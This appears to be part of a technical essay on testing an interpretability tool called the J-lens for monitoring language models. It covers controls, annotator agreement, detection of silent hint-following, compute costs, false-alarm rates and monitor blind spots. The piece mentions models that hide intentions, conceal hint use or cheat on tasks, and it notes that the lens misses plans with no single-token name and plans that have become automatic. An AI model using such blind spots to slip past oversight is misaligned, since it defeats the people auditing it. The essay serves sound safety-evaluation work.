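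If a word appears in both the J-lens and the logit lens, it is less likely to come from a quirk of the J-lens's matrix. But this is fairly weak support, because both use W_U and so share some of its preferences. The pattern of disagreement can tell us more. Davide and Collova (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, looked for words that the Italian model Minerva-7B represented but left out of its answers to 25 prompts:

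| Depth | Found by J-lens | Found by logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 |

The J-lens finds the word on more prompts than the logit lens at every depth. In the earliest layers, the J-lens alone found it on six prompts and the logit lens alone on four, and Davide and Collova take this two-way disagreement as a sign of noise. Between 61% and 94% of the depth, all four disagreements favour the J-lens. This is suggestive at best, because four coin tosses would all land the same way one time in eight. The evidence is also limited because 18 of the 25 prompts used the same kind of framing.

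Neither lens can show whether the model uses the word, which takes an intervention such as a swap. Interventions need controls too. Ni and Zou took agents that had given in to the majority and pushed their activations towards the original hidden step. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent's original answer became the most likely one:

| Direction added | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B |
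|---|---|---|
| Original hidden step | 41% | 19% |
| Hidden step from another question | 8% | 9% |
| Random | 6% | 5% |

The result for the smaller model is convincing. The 19% for the larger one is less convincing, because its error range touches that of the control and Ni and Zou chose the strength of the push after seeing the results. On Gemma and Llama, the hidden step had no more effect than the control. Pushing directly towards the original *answer* worked on every model, so the method can change an answer. But Gemma may still use the hidden step in a way that one push at one position misses.

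### Look for agreement from a different method

The last check is whether a method with different weaknesses gives the same result. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda argues that even unreliable methods are worth having because they can confirm each other. This works best when their errors are unrelated. Nanda expects the J-lens and natural language autoencoders to agree partly because both depend on the structure of the model's embeddings, so their agreement is only limited support for either. A probe trained on labelled examples, or a direction computed from average activations, gets its information differently. The experiment on intermediate sums used such averages to confirm the depths that the J-lens had shown.

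People also have to interpret the words, and they may disagree. In Davide and Collova's study, two annotators following the same written instructions gave the same label 68% of the time on a five-level scale and 84% on a yes-or-no scale. They would have agreed on about half of the yes-or-no labels by chance. Deciding whether *fake*, *panic* and *hiding* amount to an intention to deceive leaves even more room for interpretation. At a minimum, a second person should read the lists without knowing which ones come from the controls.

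### Does the lens beat reading the transcript?

A reading can pass all of these checks and still give an auditor no information beyond what is in the transcript. A commenter on Nanda's review reports testing for this. The commenter used a public J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model silently used hints, on examples where the answer was already known. The analysis was fixed in advance, and the main comparison was with TF-IDF, a simple method that scores a text by how often each word occurs in it, with more weight on words that are rare elsewhere.

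| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| J-lens on new examples | 0.746 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.690 |
| J-lens on the same questions without hints | 0.591 |
| J-lens with the written reasoning removed | 0.620 |
| J-lens with random stretches of text removed | 0.59 |

The lens scored higher than the word counter, but not by the margin the commenter had required beforehand. So the test doesn't establish that the lens adds anything to a crude analysis of the text.

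The third row is a control pairing questions that have no hint with the labels of their hinted versions. The model has no hint to follow, so a detector of hidden hint-following should do no better than guessing. The control scored 0.591, with a reported range of 0.532 to 0.659. If these scores are AUCs, as seems likely, guessing would give 0.5, which is below that range. The commenter nevertheless describes 0.591 as chance and concludes that the lens didn't produce false signs of concealment. The lens may have been picking up something about which questions make the model likely to use a hint. If so, the gap between 0.591 and 0.746 is a fairer estimate of how well it detects hidden hint-following than the gap between 0.5 and 0.746.

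The commenter also stresses that the lens kept some of its signal without the written reasoning, while the trained multi-token readers in the same test gave a constant answer. This favours the lens, but 0.620 is barely above the score on questions without hints.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks that involve analysing a model's written reasoning, such as predicting its next action, and compared several methods on them. They call simply reading the reasoning one of the best safety techniques available, but on examples unlike those in training, word frequencies and probes often did better than a language model that read the text. A new reader should therefore beat all three methods.

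The language model judge also needs clear instructions, since vague ones would make it easier to beat. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* asks its judge whether the reasoning openly says that a hint influenced the answer, and specifies that merely repeating the hinted answer doesn't count. The cleanest comparison would give the same judge the transcript alone, the transcript with its own token lists, and the transcript with lists from some other text. The lens adds something only if the judge does best with the transcript's own lists.

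Besides detection, a lens can suggest hypotheses for an auditor to test with other methods. Nanda was most impressed by the case in which Claude Opus 4.5 distrusted its fabricated search results, because the words about injection suggested an explanation that Nanda hadn't thought of on a first reading. Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful as a source of such hypotheses, but with many false positives, some from the lens and some from people misreading it.

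Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an automated auditor. According to Nanda, the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders, which split activations into learned features, and in some settings about as well as natural language autoencoders. It did much worse on cases of cheating on tasks and unexpected language switching. These comparisons are provisional because Nanda isn't certain that the answer key was right.

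### What monitoring costs

A company that wants to flag transcripts automatically has to run the lens on every token. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, activations of d numbers and a vocabulary of V tokens, ranking the whole vocabulary at one layer adds roughly this share of the model's own arithmetic:

(d + V) / (12 L d)

Most of the work goes into multiplying by W_U. A monitor can avoid it by computing the lens vectors for a list of watched words in advance and scoring only those. The table applies this arithmetic to GPT-2 medium and to a hypothetical model with 80 layers, activations of 8,192 numbers and 128,256 tokens:

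| What the monitor scores | GPT-2 medium | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 watched words at five layers | 1.7% | 0.06% |
| Whole vocabulary at one layer | 17% | 1.7% |
| Whole vocabulary at every layer | 417% | 139% |

Measurements on GPT-2 medium roughly match the first row, with 1,000 words slowing the model by about 2%. Cutting the list to 100 words only reduced the slowdown to about 1.2%, because starting each extra operation on the graphics processor takes time. Full rankings slowed the model much less than calculated, probably because the processor was handling one text at a time and had spare capacity.

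The lens only has to be fitted once. Nanda's team fitted one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight H200 graphics processors. They report that it seemed to work reasonably well, though they didn't check it thoroughly.

The lens can reveal words nobody thought to check, but a monitor that watches only a fixed list of words loses this ability. Its scores can also mislead if it applies softmax to the watched words only, because their shares then always add up to one. With a list of violent words, a question about the weather in London would still produce a "most likely" violent word, perhaps with a large share. The monitor should instead compare each word's score with a threshold set using harmless transcripts.

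False alarms may be a bigger problem than the amount of computing required. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a hidden harmful plan, and a monitor flags 60% of those and 1% of the rest. In a million transcripts, it would flag 60 of the 100 with a plan and about 10,000 without one, so only about one flag in 170 would be correct. The monitor could still be useful, since people or slower methods would only have to examine about 1% of the transcripts, but a flag alone would not establish that a transcript contains a plan.

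### Why a clean readout is not proof of safety

In the same invented example, the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a transcript contains no plan. It lowers the chance of a plan from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 25,000. This assumes that the 60% detection rate applies to the plan in question, but developers can measure that rate only on plans they already know about, usually in models they have trained to misbehave.

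The rate is probably lower for plans that have no single-token name and plans that have become automatic, both of which Gurnee and colleagues expect the J-lens to miss. Adding words to the watch list would not help with either kind. They recommend using the J-lens alongside other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, and decline to claim that monitoring J-space is sufficient.
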